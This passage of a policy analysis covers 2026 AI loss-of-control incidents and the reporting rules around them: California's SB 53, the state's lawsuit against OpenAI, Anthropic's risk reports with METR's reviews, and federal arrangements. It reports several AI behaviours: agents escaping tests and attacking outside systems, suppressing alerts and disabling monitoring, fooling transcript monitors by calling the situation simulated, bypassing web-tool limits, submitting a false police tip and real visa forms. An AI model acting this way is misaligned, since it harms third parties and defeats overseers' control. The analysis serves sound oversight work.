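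The third amendment matters because nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the research model behind most of the attack was above the compute threshold. If it wasn't, SB 53 would not have required a report on it even if its agents had killed someone. Developers are also learning to build more capable models with less computing power, so more dangerous models may fall below the threshold in future.

The amendments on investigations and risk reports would do more to change the state's role. Cal OES could compel records and testimony, tell a developer which questions to investigate, examine its systems with outside experts, and publish the findings. Developers would have to keep evidence of an incident for five years. The quarterly reports would cover each catastrophic risk and the risks of automated AI research, and a developer would have 24 hours to tell Cal OES if a risk rose substantially above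 the level it had last reported. These are all monitoring measures, and none of the seven amendments would let the state stop a model. The governor's panel goes further on that point.

### Cost, over-reporting and confidentiality

LawAI's proposal sets no minimum level of seriousness for circumventing a developer's controls. Developers might have to report a coding agent that opened a blocked website during a routine test, and companies run agents by the tens of thousands. LawAI does not say whether it would keep SB 53's exception for tests designed to provoke deception. Without a similar exception, developers might have to report successful safety tests, which would give them a reason to run fewer. The legislature could reduce the problem by letting developers list minor events together and requiring full reports only for the rest.

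The near-miss amendment depends on the developer's own opinion of what is material. This avoids legal uncertainty but makes the duty hard to enforce, because a company that did not report an event could say it had not considered the event material.

Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* defends the present law. It argues that the field has no agreed standards for dangerous behaviour, and that SB 53's reports should give legislators the information they need to write better rules. This argument is a good reason to avoid detailed technical requirements, but it also supports wider reporting. Legislators learned a great deal from the Hugging Face breach, which SB 53 did not require anyone to report. Reason Foundation also accepts that a fixed compute threshold may stop matching what models can do.

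The proposals would vary widely in cost. Reporting an incident to Cal OES costs little compared with training a frontier model, whereas continuous monitoring, outside testing and quarterly risk reports would take staff and computing power. The panel's baseline standards would apply to every AI developer, so they could affect companies that now have no duties under SB 53. The cost to a small company would depend on the standards' requirements, which the state has not decided.

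Confidentiality is a harder problem, because a useful account of how a model escaped may describe a software flaw that nobody has fixed, and every additional reader makes a leak more likely. Companies may also write less if they expect officials in several states to read their reports. LawAI proposes requiring other governments to protect the reports as strictly as California does, and keeping warnings to other developers confidential. Some risk would remain, but secrecy can also leave other developers exposed. OpenAI's agents escaped by combining previously unknown software flaws, and any developer that used the same software needed to know about them.

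### The lawsuit against OpenAI

California took other action in the meantime. Attorney General Rob Bonta announced an investigation of OpenAI in September, served a subpoena on 30 September and sued on 16 November, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The defendants are the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC.

The case relies on two bodies of law that long predate frontier AI. Bonta argues that OpenAI violated California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, by misleading the public about its safety and security. He also argues that the company's testing was a public nuisance, meaning an interference with rights that a community shares, because it endangered infrastructure, institutions and the public. Neither claim requires him to show that the breach was a critical safety incident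 or that OpenAI missed a reporting deadline.

The investigation has already produced information that SB 53 did not. Xinhua reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 losses of control over agents in its tests. It had made only 27 of them public. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that the state also calls the attack on Hugging Face "entirely foreseeable".

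OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the suit appeared to single out one company for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. He also pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published since the breach (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

Bonta is asking for civil penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. The total would depend on how the court counted violations. If it treated each of 80 incidents as one violation by both defendants, the penalty would be $400,000 (80 × 2 × $2,500), less than half of SB 53's maximum for a single violation. If it counted a separate violation for every user misled by a false statement, the total could reach billions of dollars.

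He also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations, and is seeking court orders requiring it to change its practices. Such an order could restrict how OpenAI tests its models, which SB 53 gives Cal OES no power to do.

But the state would first have to win its lawsuit, and OpenAI could argue that an intrusion into one company's servers did not interfere with rights shared by the community, and that a risk of wider harm is not enough. Lawsuits are also slow, and this one began four months after the breach. Bonta opened his investigation only after the attack became public, so these older laws are a poor substitute for a duty to report incidents that nobody outside the company has noticed.

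The suit could also make companies more cautious about what they publish. Boone reports that Bonta cited OpenAI's own disclosure in October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring, and its later finding that more capable models are harder to supervise. The European Commission does not treat an incident report as an admission of wrongdoing, but none of LawAI's seven amendments would give companies in California a similar assurance.

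## What developers disclosed in 2026 and what reviewers found

Hugging Face noticed the July breach before OpenAI did. Governments depend mostly on what developers write about their own models to learn that a model is hard to control before it harms anyone. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published the most complete such report of 2026 in August. Outside reviewers agreed with the report's main conclusion but doubted that Anthropic's methods would have revealed a higher risk if there had been one.

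### Anthropic's August risk report

Anthropic publishes risk reports every three to six months under its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of safety commitments. Its 186-page *Risk Report* (2026) considers three dangers: misaligned models in high-stakes settings, AI that automates research and development, and chemical and biological weapons. The misalignment section mainly concerns Claude Mythos 5 and "Model 2", an internal model that Anthropic does not plan to release. As of 15 July, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment "low", up from "very low" in February, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

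Anthropic supports the rating with eight claims, most of which concern one of three subjects:

- Capabilities: the models are unlikely to be good at doing harm covertly.
- Alignment: the misalignment Anthropic knows about would do little harm, and severe, pervasive misalignment that it has not found is very unlikely.
- Safeguards: if a model were misaligned after all, monitoring and other barriers would probably prevent a catastrophe.

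Anthropic thinks its safeguards would be only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if a model had pervasive misalignment that nobody had found. The argument for that case depends heavily on the first two subjects.

Anthropic also lists reasons it might be wrong. Models might have stronger covert abilities, or recognise tests more often, than the company believes. Abilities might change suddenly as models grow, and some misalignment might appear only in situations that testers have not tried. The first two possibilities are especially worrying in combination, because a model that could hide its abilities and recognise a test might produce much the same test results as a safe one.

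The report does contain admissions that no incident-reporting law clearly required. The Next Web reported that Anthropic's filters against help with biological weapons had not covered contractors' conversations with its models between May 2025 and April 2026. This gap concerns misuse, not loss of control, but its disclosure shows that a risk report can reveal a failure that has hurt nobody. Such disclosure can be slow, as the public learned of the gap about four months after it closed.

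### METR's partial agreement

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is METR's assessment of Anthropic's misalignment argument. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but it made no redactions, and METR did not change its conclusions in response to Anthropic's comments.

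The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right about the level of risk in July. But they thought the risk was low mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and gave less credit to safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

The reason for a "low" risk rating affects how long the rating will hold. A model that is safe only because it lacks certain skills becomes more dangerous as it gains them, whereas a well-aligned model may remain safe as it becomes more capable. An official who saw only the rating could not tell whether it was based on good alignment or missing skills.

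Jurkovic and colleagues also saw examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, which made them think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. California officials may know less than METR did, since Cal OES receives only summaries of such assessments.

METR had much better access for two publications in November, both about automated research. Anthropic shared extensive non-public data for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions removed confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, but readers can't check much of the reasoning behind them.

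METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that these models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. METR had been more critical of the equivalent section in the previous report. Its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim of very low risk in February.

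Anthropic's reason for the November redactions is fair for a public document, but it would not justify withholding the evidence from a government that kept it confidential. Unlike Cal OES, the EU's AI Office can demand such evidence.

### Incidents that testing and monitoring missed

In March, METR (2026) reviewed an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. It agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible", partly because the public had used the model for weeks without a major incident. Five months later, Anthropic discovered that an early version of the model had broken into outside systems in January, during a cybersecurity test. METR's point about public use was still correct, but at the time of the review neither METR nor Anthropic knew about the January incident, which was directly relevant to the risk.

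The January break-in was one of four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems. All four happened in tests that the same outside partner had built and mistakenly connected to the internet. Anthropic disclosed three of them on 30 July. Its first search had missed some relevant transcripts, so it found the fourth only in August, while gathering material for METR. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

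Anthropic acknowledged in September that it had no warning from its pre-release testing of misalignment this severe. It also revised its July explanation, which had described the incidents as closer to operational failures because Claude's written reasoning repeatedly described the real internet as a simulation. After further experiments, Anthropic concluded that Claude had interpreted the evidence selectively and pursued its task recklessly. An authority that received only a short report soon after discovery, as SB 53 requires for reportable incidents, might never have learned that the first explanation was wrong.

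Anthropic also tested whether its monitors would have caught the incidents. New monitors that block dangerous actions as they happen caught this behaviour reliably. But new monitors that review transcripts afterwards for sabotage and reckless behaviour would have missed the incident involving Claude Mythos 5, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to classify the situation as one with nothing real at stake. A developer could therefore accurately report that it monitors nearly everything its models do and still miss its most serious incident.

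The July incidents also exposed a gap in Anthropic's monitoring and containment work. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that this work had overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outside partners. The company has since asked partners that test unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to isolate their tests, state explicitly what is out of bounds, and monitor each run as it happens.

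The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) discovered another problem by running its own test. It gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with the usual cyber safeguards switched off and internet access deliberately switched on. In nine of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). AISI published its findings on 4 August. The test itself caused the incident, which is a serious drawback, but the British government did not have to wait for a developer to notice the behaviour and decide whether to report it.

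### Claude's actions on real websites

On 9 October, Anthropic disclosed more cases. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes Claude exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting a sensitive form on a real website, reaching data that should have required a token or a fee, and using link-shortening services to get around limits on its web tool.

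Some of the sites belonged to US federal, state or local government agencies. Anthropic notified each agency and briefed the White House. The company described the impact as minimal and considered the behaviour much less severe than the earlier break-ins. It also cut live web access for its internal evaluations (Southern, 2026, *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*).

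Fortune reported in October that Claude Haiku 4.5 had submitted a false tip in July to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The site marked the tip as spam, so it probably did little harm, but the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

No law discussed so far clearly required Anthropic to report any of this. The New York and Illinois laws were not yet in force. California's would have required a report only after an injury, a catastrophe, or deception of Anthropic that showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. It also covers only models above its compute threshold, and it is not publicly known whether Haiku 4.5 is one of them.

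The table applies three sets of rules to the four types of behaviour, assuming the models are covered and nobody was hurt. The last column uses LawAI's proposed amendments to SB 53.

| Behaviour | California's 2025 text | European Commission's reading of the AI Act | LawAI's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running commands on a server through a software flaw | Not reportable | Arguably reportable if the breach was serious | Probably reportable as an autonomous cyberattack |
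| Submitting a sensitive form | Not reportable | Not reportable | Only if Anthropic considered it material to public safety |
| Reaching restricted data | Not reportable | Only if the breach was serious | Possibly reportable as a cyberattack |
| Getting around limits on its own web tool | Only if it deceived Anthropic and materially increased catastrophic risk | Probably not reportable | Probably reportable as circumvention of the developer's controls |

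Under LawAI's proposal, Anthropic would probably have to tell California about an incident involving a link shortener but might not have to mention a false murder tip. In the first case, a model evaded its developer's limits, which an authority concerned with loss of control needs to know about. The false tip mattered most to the police. A law that served both the authority and the police would need a separate duty to notify whoever the model affected.

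A shorter reporting deadline might not have helped Philadelphia much either, because even New York's 72-hour deadline starts running only when the developer becomes aware of an incident. LawAI has proposed requiring developers to have reasonable procedures for detecting incidents, which would address that part of the delay.

### The complaint about OpenAI's Astra release

Anthropic's reports were incomplete but did address loss of control. In September, the Midas Project, a non-profit that scrutinises AI companies, accused OpenAI of releasing models without a loss-of-control assessment it had promised. The group alleged at least three violations of SB 53 in 2026 (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*).

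The complaint concerns OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, which the company published in May to comply with SB 53. In it, OpenAI committed to assessing each new model in four areas: cyber offence, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It would assign the model a tier from one to three in each area and apply the safeguards for that tier. OpenAI released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 itself in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. The system cards for these models list no tiers for any of the four areas.

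OpenAI assessed GPT-5.6 and Astra under its older Preparedness Framework and gave Astra the highest rating, "critical", for its cyber abilities. But the Midas Project points out that the older framework has no assessment for loss of control. OpenAI therefore appears not to have published one for Astra, less than two months after disclosing that its models had escaped a test.

OpenAI told Fortune that it was "confident" it had complied with SB 53. It called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach and said the newer document explains how OpenAI's practices fit particular legal requirements. This suggests OpenAI would argue that the newer document describes what it already does and adds no promises. That argument is hard to reconcile with the newer document's commitment to assign tiers that the older framework does not use.

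SB 53 requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments when they release a new model. OpenAI might also argue that it assigned the tiers privately and never promised to publish them, but if it assessed loss of control, it should have published a summary. If it made no such assessment, it seems to have broken its own framework. OpenAI could perhaps argue that its tiers measure something other than catastrophic risk as SB 53 defines it.

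European officials may have information that Californians lack. The framework's four areas are the same as the four systemic risks in the EU's Code of Practice, which OpenAI has signed. If Astra is on the EU market, OpenAI should have sent the AI Office an assessment of Astra's loss-of-control risk.

By early December 2026, California's attorney general did not appear to have announced any finding or penalty in response to the complaint, and his November lawsuit against OpenAI relies on older laws. If a court treated each of the three releases as one violation, the maximum penalty would be $3 million.

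The Midas Project could make its case because the assessments should have been public. It would have had much more trouble checking a promise about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

### How much AI research AI agents now run

Most public reports also leave out how much of a developer's research its own models do. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) uses "handoff" to mean the process by which companies delegate this research to AI agents. Agents first take over the work, then the review of other agents' work, and finally decisions about what to study and which models to release.

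Researchers at Apollo Research fear that a misaligned agent could influence the training of its successor or sabotage tests that might expose a problem. The next model could then be more capable and also misaligned, and people would be less likely to notice as agents took over more of the review.

Companies have published some relevant figures voluntarily, but they do not measure the same things.

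| Company | Measure | Figure |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Share of AI research and development that AI "leads", with people supervising | 26% in August 2026, up from under 1% in February |
| Anthropic | Transcripts that its monitors flag | About 100,000 a week |
| Anthropic | Flagged transcripts that people review | About 50 a week |
| OpenAI | Agent effort for each workday of human labour in its research organisation | 5.7 workdays |
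| OpenAI | Internal coding transcripts that reach human review | 0.001% to 0.01% |

Anthropic's monitors flag one or two transcripts per thousand, which implies 50 to 100 million transcripts a week on the internal platform the company uses most. People therefore review roughly one transcript in every one to two million.

That fraction is not alarming in itself, because most transcripts are probably routine. The number of serious problems that both the monitors and the people miss matters more, and no company has published it. Pistillo and colleagues propose measuring it by planting flaws, such as backdoors in code, and counting how many go unnoticed. American airport security similarly projects images of fictitious weapons onto scanner screens to test whether staff notice them.

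They would also measure the time between an agent's action and an effective response. In one incident that OpenAI disclosed, its monitoring system flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours. Reviewers could also fall behind. If an incident produced 5,000 flags and people reviewed 50 a week, clearing them would take 100 weeks, although a company would presumably add reviewers in an emergency.

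Existing reporting duties cover only part of this. Pistillo and colleagues note that model reports describe individual models at release, not how a company organises its research. California's internal-use summaries could include information about handoff, but the law does not specify any metrics. They therefore propose that a US federal centre for AI standards develop common metrics, which companies would report confidentially to officials or include in the documents that state laws already require. Independent assessors would check the figures.

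The paper's summary overstates how much companies have handed over to agents. It treats the rise to 26% as a sign that companies are increasingly giving agents safety assessments and release decisions, but according to the paper's own evidence, people still make the most consequential decisions. The case for reporting is just as strong, because officials could more easily notice a transfer of those decisions if they had started measuring before it happened.

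### A score for loss of control

Comparable reports would also need comparable tests, which developers currently choose for themselves. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*, propose a single score built from 29 tasks. The tasks measure 13 aspects of a model's behaviour, which the authors group into three factors:

- Misaligned motive (M) includes self-preservation, power-seeking and a tendency to seek approval at the expense of truth or safety.
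- Harm-enabling capability (C) covers autonomy, cyber skills, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats.
- Monitoring evasion (E) includes recognising the situation the model is in, deliberately underperforming, deception and sabotage of controls.

They multiply the three factor scores:

Loss-of-control score = M × C × E

The three factors are multiplied because a model needs all of them to be dangerous in this way. A model that scored 0.5 for motive, 0.8 for capability and 0.5 for evasion would get 0.20, while one with the same motive and capability scores but 0.1 for evasion would get 0.04. Averaging the factors would give 0.60 and 0.47, making the two models look much more alike. The paper reports a real contrast of this kind between GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. They had similar capabilities, but GPT-5.2 failed less often in simulated scenarios, which the paper attributes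 to a difference in evasion.

To check whether the score predicts anything, Huang and colleagues built 400 cases, with 20 variations on each of 20 scenarios. The scenarios included agents that secretly pursued a second objective and groups of agents that worked together to get around restrictions. A model failed a case only if it achieved the harmful objective and a second AI model that reviewed the finished transcript did not notice.

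Across 13 models, the correlation between the score and the average failure rate was 0.84, where 1 would be a perfect match. The correlation fell to 0.57 for results on individual scenarios, so the score is better at ranking models than at predicting how a model will fail. The sample is also small, and by the standard formula, the 95% confidence interval for the 0.84 correlation runs from about 0.54 to 0.95. Five of the models belong to Alibaba's Qwen family, so they are not fully independent examples.

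The validation is also partly circular, because Huang and colleagues built each scenario around one aspect from each factor, then compared the results with scores for the same aspects. A strong correlation therefore shows that short tests predict behaviour in longer simulations of the same kind. This is useful because short tests are cheaper, but it does not show that they predict real incidents.

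All 400 cases took place in contained simulations because nobody can safely cause a real loss of control to check a forecast. Models may behave differently in simulations. When Anthropic recreated the Mythos 5 incident as a simulation, newer Claude models took harmful actions only after stating that the environment was simulated, and Anthropic was unsure how far the results applied to the real world. A model could also lower its overall score by deliberately doing badly on capability tests, unless the evasion tests detected this.

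The study tested three proprietary models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro) and ten open-weight models. None of them was involved in the Hugging Face breach or the four break-ins by Claude models. Running the same 29 tasks on the models that were involved would better test whether the score could have given a government any warning.

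## What US federal agencies must report and what companies tell them voluntarily

No federal law clearly requires an AI developer to tell the US government that a model has escaped the developer's control (Fischer and Presta, *AI Goes Off Script*, 2026). Congress has ordered the Defense Department to report on very advanced AI, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is using older law to demand answers from OpenAI and Anthropic. Developers volunteer almost everything else they tell federal officials.

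The results have been uneven at other companies too. Google's Gemini hacked three companies during a test conducted by an outside laboratory. According to Fischer and Presta, Google told the public nearly two months later, when *The Wall Street Journal* asked it for comment.

### The Defense Department's report on advanced AI

Congress sets defence policy in the annual National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA). Legislators attach many other measures to it because it is one of the few bills they expect to pass every year. The act for fiscal 2026 became law on 18 December 2025 and contains nearly two dozen provisions on AI, according to *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026).

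One of them, section 1535, required the secretary of defense to set up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee by 1 April 2026. AGORA, an online collection of AI laws, includes the text as *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025). The deputy secretary of defense and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff lead the committee. The other members include the second-ranking officers of the armed services, four under secretaries and the department's chief AI officer. The act reserves no seat for AI developers or independent safety researchers.

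The committee must meet at least every three months. Its tasks include:

- writing a policy on how the department will evaluate, adopt and govern AI systems "more advanced than any existing" ones, including any that approach artificial general intelligence (AGI)
- forecasting which technologies could lead to AGI
- assessing how adversaries might use advanced AI, and how to defend against it
- developing a strategy for the department's own use of advanced AI, with safeguards that keep people involved in decisions

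The last task, the most relevant to loss of control, requires the committee to assess how advanced AI would affect commanders' oversight of their missions, including people's ability to override a system through technical, policy or other operational controls. The safeguards need to preserve "appropriate human decision making" only "to the extent practical", which leaves room for systems that act faster than anyone can supervise. The act does not define AGI, as Lawfare notes, so the committee will have to decide which systems approach it.

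By 31 January 2027, the deputy secretary must send the committee's findings to the congressional defense committees (the armed services and appropriations committees of both houses). The report must be unclassified, though it may have a classified annex, and the department must publish the unclassified part. This is more openness than California requires for its summaries of internal-use risk. But the federal act requires only one report, and the committee's mandate expires at the end of 2027.

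The report will be about the Defense Department and its adversaries, not about what happens inside AI companies. Section 1535 gives the committee no power to demand information from developers and does not require it to list incidents. The report could cover every required subject without mentioning the Hugging Face breach. The committee may still hear about some incidents, because one of its members, the under secretary for research and engineering, is also designing a federal system for companies to report them.

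### Other reports that agencies owe

The same defence act requires the department to assess its major AI systems by 2028 and then brief Congress, according to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533 ("Artificial intelligence model assessment and oversight")*. The assessment could reveal a military system that operators struggle to control, but it would not include a developer's unreleased research model, because it covers only systems the department uses.

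Congress may add to these duties in the defence and intelligence bills for fiscal 2027. The Senate Armed Services Committee reported its version of the defence bill on 15 June 2026, according to Bill Sponsor's *S. 4784* (2026). The bill will not require agencies to report anything unless both houses pass a final text and the president signs it.

Civilian agencies also publish inventories of the purposes for which they use AI, such as sorting claims or summarising documents. These inventories can show where an agency depends on AI, which matters if a system later fails, but they are not designed to record that a company's model escaped its test environment.

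### Testing agreements with the Commerce Department

The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests advanced models by agreement with their developers. Its predecessor signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024. According to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026), CAISI added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models.

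Developers often give CAISI versions of their models with reduced safeguards or none, according to Digital Watch's *CAISI expands frontier AI testing with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI*. These versions are useful for studying loss of control, because OpenAI's agents were running without many of their usual safeguards when they attacked Hugging Face. Officials who run their own tests can also see a model's behaviour directly instead of relying on the developer's summary. The UK's AI Security Institute found Claude's unsanctioned actions through its own tests.

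Testing a model is different from receiving reports of what it has recently done inside the company. The agreements provide for sharing information and "voluntary product improvements", but CAISI cannot order a developer to hand over a model, explain an incident or delay a release. Its tests focus mainly on national security, so they may show that a model can write a working cyberattack but not whether it would launch one unprompted.

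### The White House framework

President Trump widened the voluntary arrangements on 2 June 2026 with an executive order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. According to JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models* (2026), the order calls for a classified process to measure models' cyber capabilities and decide which models count as a "covered frontier model". Developers of those models can then let the government test them before release.

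Some people involved wanted the testing to be compulsory. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, helped keep it voluntary and limit the testing window to 30 days, according to a source in Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026). The order also rules out using its provisions to create "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". That wording rules out compulsory approval before release but does not mention compulsory incident reports.

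The framework has two gaps in covering loss of control. It selects models by their hacking ability, so it might never cover a model that was poor at hacking but good at evading oversight. The 30-day window also depends on a model's release, so it would never have applied to the unreleased research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack.

Little else is known about the terms. PYMNTS's *White House Finalizes Voluntary AI Cybersecurity Testing Framework* (2026), citing Reuters, reported on 3 August that the framework was complete. Forlini (2026), writing in Fortune, described companies reviewing a draft in Washington the next day. She reported that the White House did not plan to publish it and would share the details only with companies that might take part. Keeping the cyber tests secret makes sense, because developers who had seen the questions could train a model to do well on them.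 It is harder to see why the government needs to hide whether participants have promised to report incidents.

### The September accord

On 29 September, Trump and six companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia) signed an accord on "super intelligence", the administration's term for the most advanced AI. Microsoft, which has a testing agreement with CAISI, did not sign.

The companies promised four layers of oversight, including internal controls, internal and external audits, and scrutiny by their boards, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. An external audit could find an incident that a company had missed, but the promises are mainly about how a company supervises itself. Basu (2026) summed up part of the deal as "police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

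Trump has called the accord "morally binding", and the White House was considering whether to make it legally binding. The vice president presented it as evidence that the administration would rather work with AI companies than regulate them, according to Robles (2026) in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*.

### A notice requirement with no law behind it

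The administration's tone changed within ten days. On 8 October, Anthropic told the State Department that a model it was testing had submitted 20 visa applications through the department's public website, one in May and the rest in August. The model was supposed to fill in a practice form, but when that failed to load, it found and submitted the real one, as Hoefer (2026) recounts in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*. The department processed none of the applications.

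The next day, the leaders of Trump's new Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force, said that companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and repair any harm. They called this process "not optional" and "a critical national security obligation". Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026) published the statement in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* and noted that it did not explain how the government would enforce the requirement or what the penalties would be.

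The statement is probably not a legal mandate. It refers to the memorandum of understanding the companies had signed but cites no statute, and a task force cannot create a duty for private companies by announcing one. It also leaves "incident" undefined, and "immediately" could mean within hours or after a preliminary investigation. Anthropic had discovered the visa applications in late September, so at least eight days passed before it told the State Department.

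Companies may comply anyway, because the government buys AI systems and can investigate the firms that make them. Few developers would want to be the first to ignore a public warning from Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, who chairs the task force. But this pressure works only if the government finds out about incidents that companies conceal.

On 15 October, the task force adopted its charter, which started a 120-day period for deciding how the government should handle advanced AI. It put Emil Michael, the under secretary who also sits on the Defense Department's steering committee, in charge of building the reporting system. It also agreed to commission a study from the president's science advisers that will cover "model control and accountability". *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the task force did not discuss any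 new laws or rules at the meeting.

### A federal definition of a control incident

A day after the meeting, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published voluntary practices for handling incidents that occur while companies train and evaluate AI agents. The document defines a reportable event better than any of the state laws do.

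Hoefer describes a "super intelligence control incident" as an event in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take, and those actions compromise the policies, controls or security measures that limit its task or preserve human oversight. An event can qualify even if it affects nobody outside the company. Companies can also report a "control near-miss", which is an event that creates a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of such an incident.

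This definition covers many events that SB 53 leaves out, probably including the warning signs at OpenAI in late May, because it does not depend on harm, deception or catastrophic risk. The developer would still have to decide what is "significant", but an engineer can judge that from the access an agent gained and the controls it bypassed.

The definition excludes behaviour caused mainly by an attacker, such as through a "prompt injection", in which someone hides instructions in material that the model reads. The distinction is useful because the two problems have different remedies. But in the first hours after an event, a developer may not know whether an attacker was involved, so it would make sense to report the event first and classify it later.

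The practices also call for tamper-resistant logs, a reconstruction of what the agents did, a root-cause analysis, and stronger controls before work resumes. No law requires companies to follow these practices, but a company that did would give officials much more information than SB 53's short statement.

Candid reports can also be used against the companies that write them. Hoefer points out that a good report may show what engineers knew and when, which is what a plaintiff or prosecutor wants to find out. *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, published by the software company Emergent, reports that in mid-November the task force advised agencies to limit companies' regulatory liability for 12 months to encourage reporting. If that is right, the advice would only partly reassure companies, because it would not bind state attorneys general or private plaintiffs. California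 has already cited OpenAI's own disclosures in its lawsuit.

### The Federal Trade Commission's demands

The FTC enforces federal law against unfair or deceptive business practices. Its inquiry into OpenAI and Anthropic became public on 30 September 2026. *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) reported that the inquiry had begun earlier that year and also covered METR.

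On 14 October the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands, which work like subpoenas. Each runs to more than 50 pages and asks for documents about security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies, according to a source cited by Curi (2026) in *Scoop*. The FTC also plans to make senior executives testify and to send demands to other AI organisations. A company can object, but if it refuses to comply, the FTC can ask a federal court to order it to. Officials can't do this under any of the voluntary arrangements. For example, Law360's *OpenAI Faces Senate Probe Into Hugging Face Breach* reported that members of a Senate subcommittee wrote to OpenAI's chief executive with questions about the breach, but companies are not required to answer such letters.

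The demands could reveal incidents that nobody outside the companies knows about, as California's investigation of OpenAI did. The FTC would normally keep its documents confidential during an investigation, so the public might learn of any new incidents only if the agency sued or settled.

Consumer-protection law fits some of these events poorly. The FTC could argue that a company deceived customers if it advertised strong safeguards while knowing that its agents had repeatedly escaped, which may be why the agency wants marketing materials. The FTC would have more trouble showing that an unreleased model's attack on another business was unfair to consumers, especially if the attack exposed little personal data. The inquiry also covers past events, and a company that answers every question has no continuing duty under this law to tell the FTC about its next incident.

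The FTC can also order companies to file annual or special reports for a study under section 6(b) of its founding statute, even if it does not suspect them of breaking the law. In a study of AI investments and partnerships, it gave companies 45 days to respond. The FTC could probably use this power, without a new law, to order every large developer to report its control incidents each year, but it does not appear to have done so. Annual reports would be too slow for an emergency, but they would let officials compare companies.

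### Whether any agency is entitled to be told

In the earlier example of a harmless escape, engineers deleted the model's outside copies the next day. Several federal bodies might hear about the escape, but none has a clear legal right to be told.

| Federal body | How it might learn of the escape |
|---|---|
| CAISI | The developer mentions it, or the model behaves similarly in one of CAISI's own tests |
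| Super Intelligence Force | The developer honours the October statement |
| NIST, NSA and CISA | The developer follows the voluntary practices |
| FTC | The FTC asks, as part of a consumer-protection investigation or a study |
| Congress | An agency that already knows includes the escape in a report |

Other federal rules might require notice if, for instance, the escape exposed protected data or breached a government contract, but the loss of control would not itself create the duty. Criminal law does not fill the gap either. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act punishes people who intentionally access a computer without authorisation, and Fischer and Presta observe that when an AI system acts by itself, it is hard to identify anyone who clearly had that intention.

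Federal agencies have received some information under the current arrangements, such as Anthropic's notice to the State Department. But GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* concludes that existing reporting rules, including those outside the federal government, do not reliably ensure that companies report incidents or that anyone independent investigates them.

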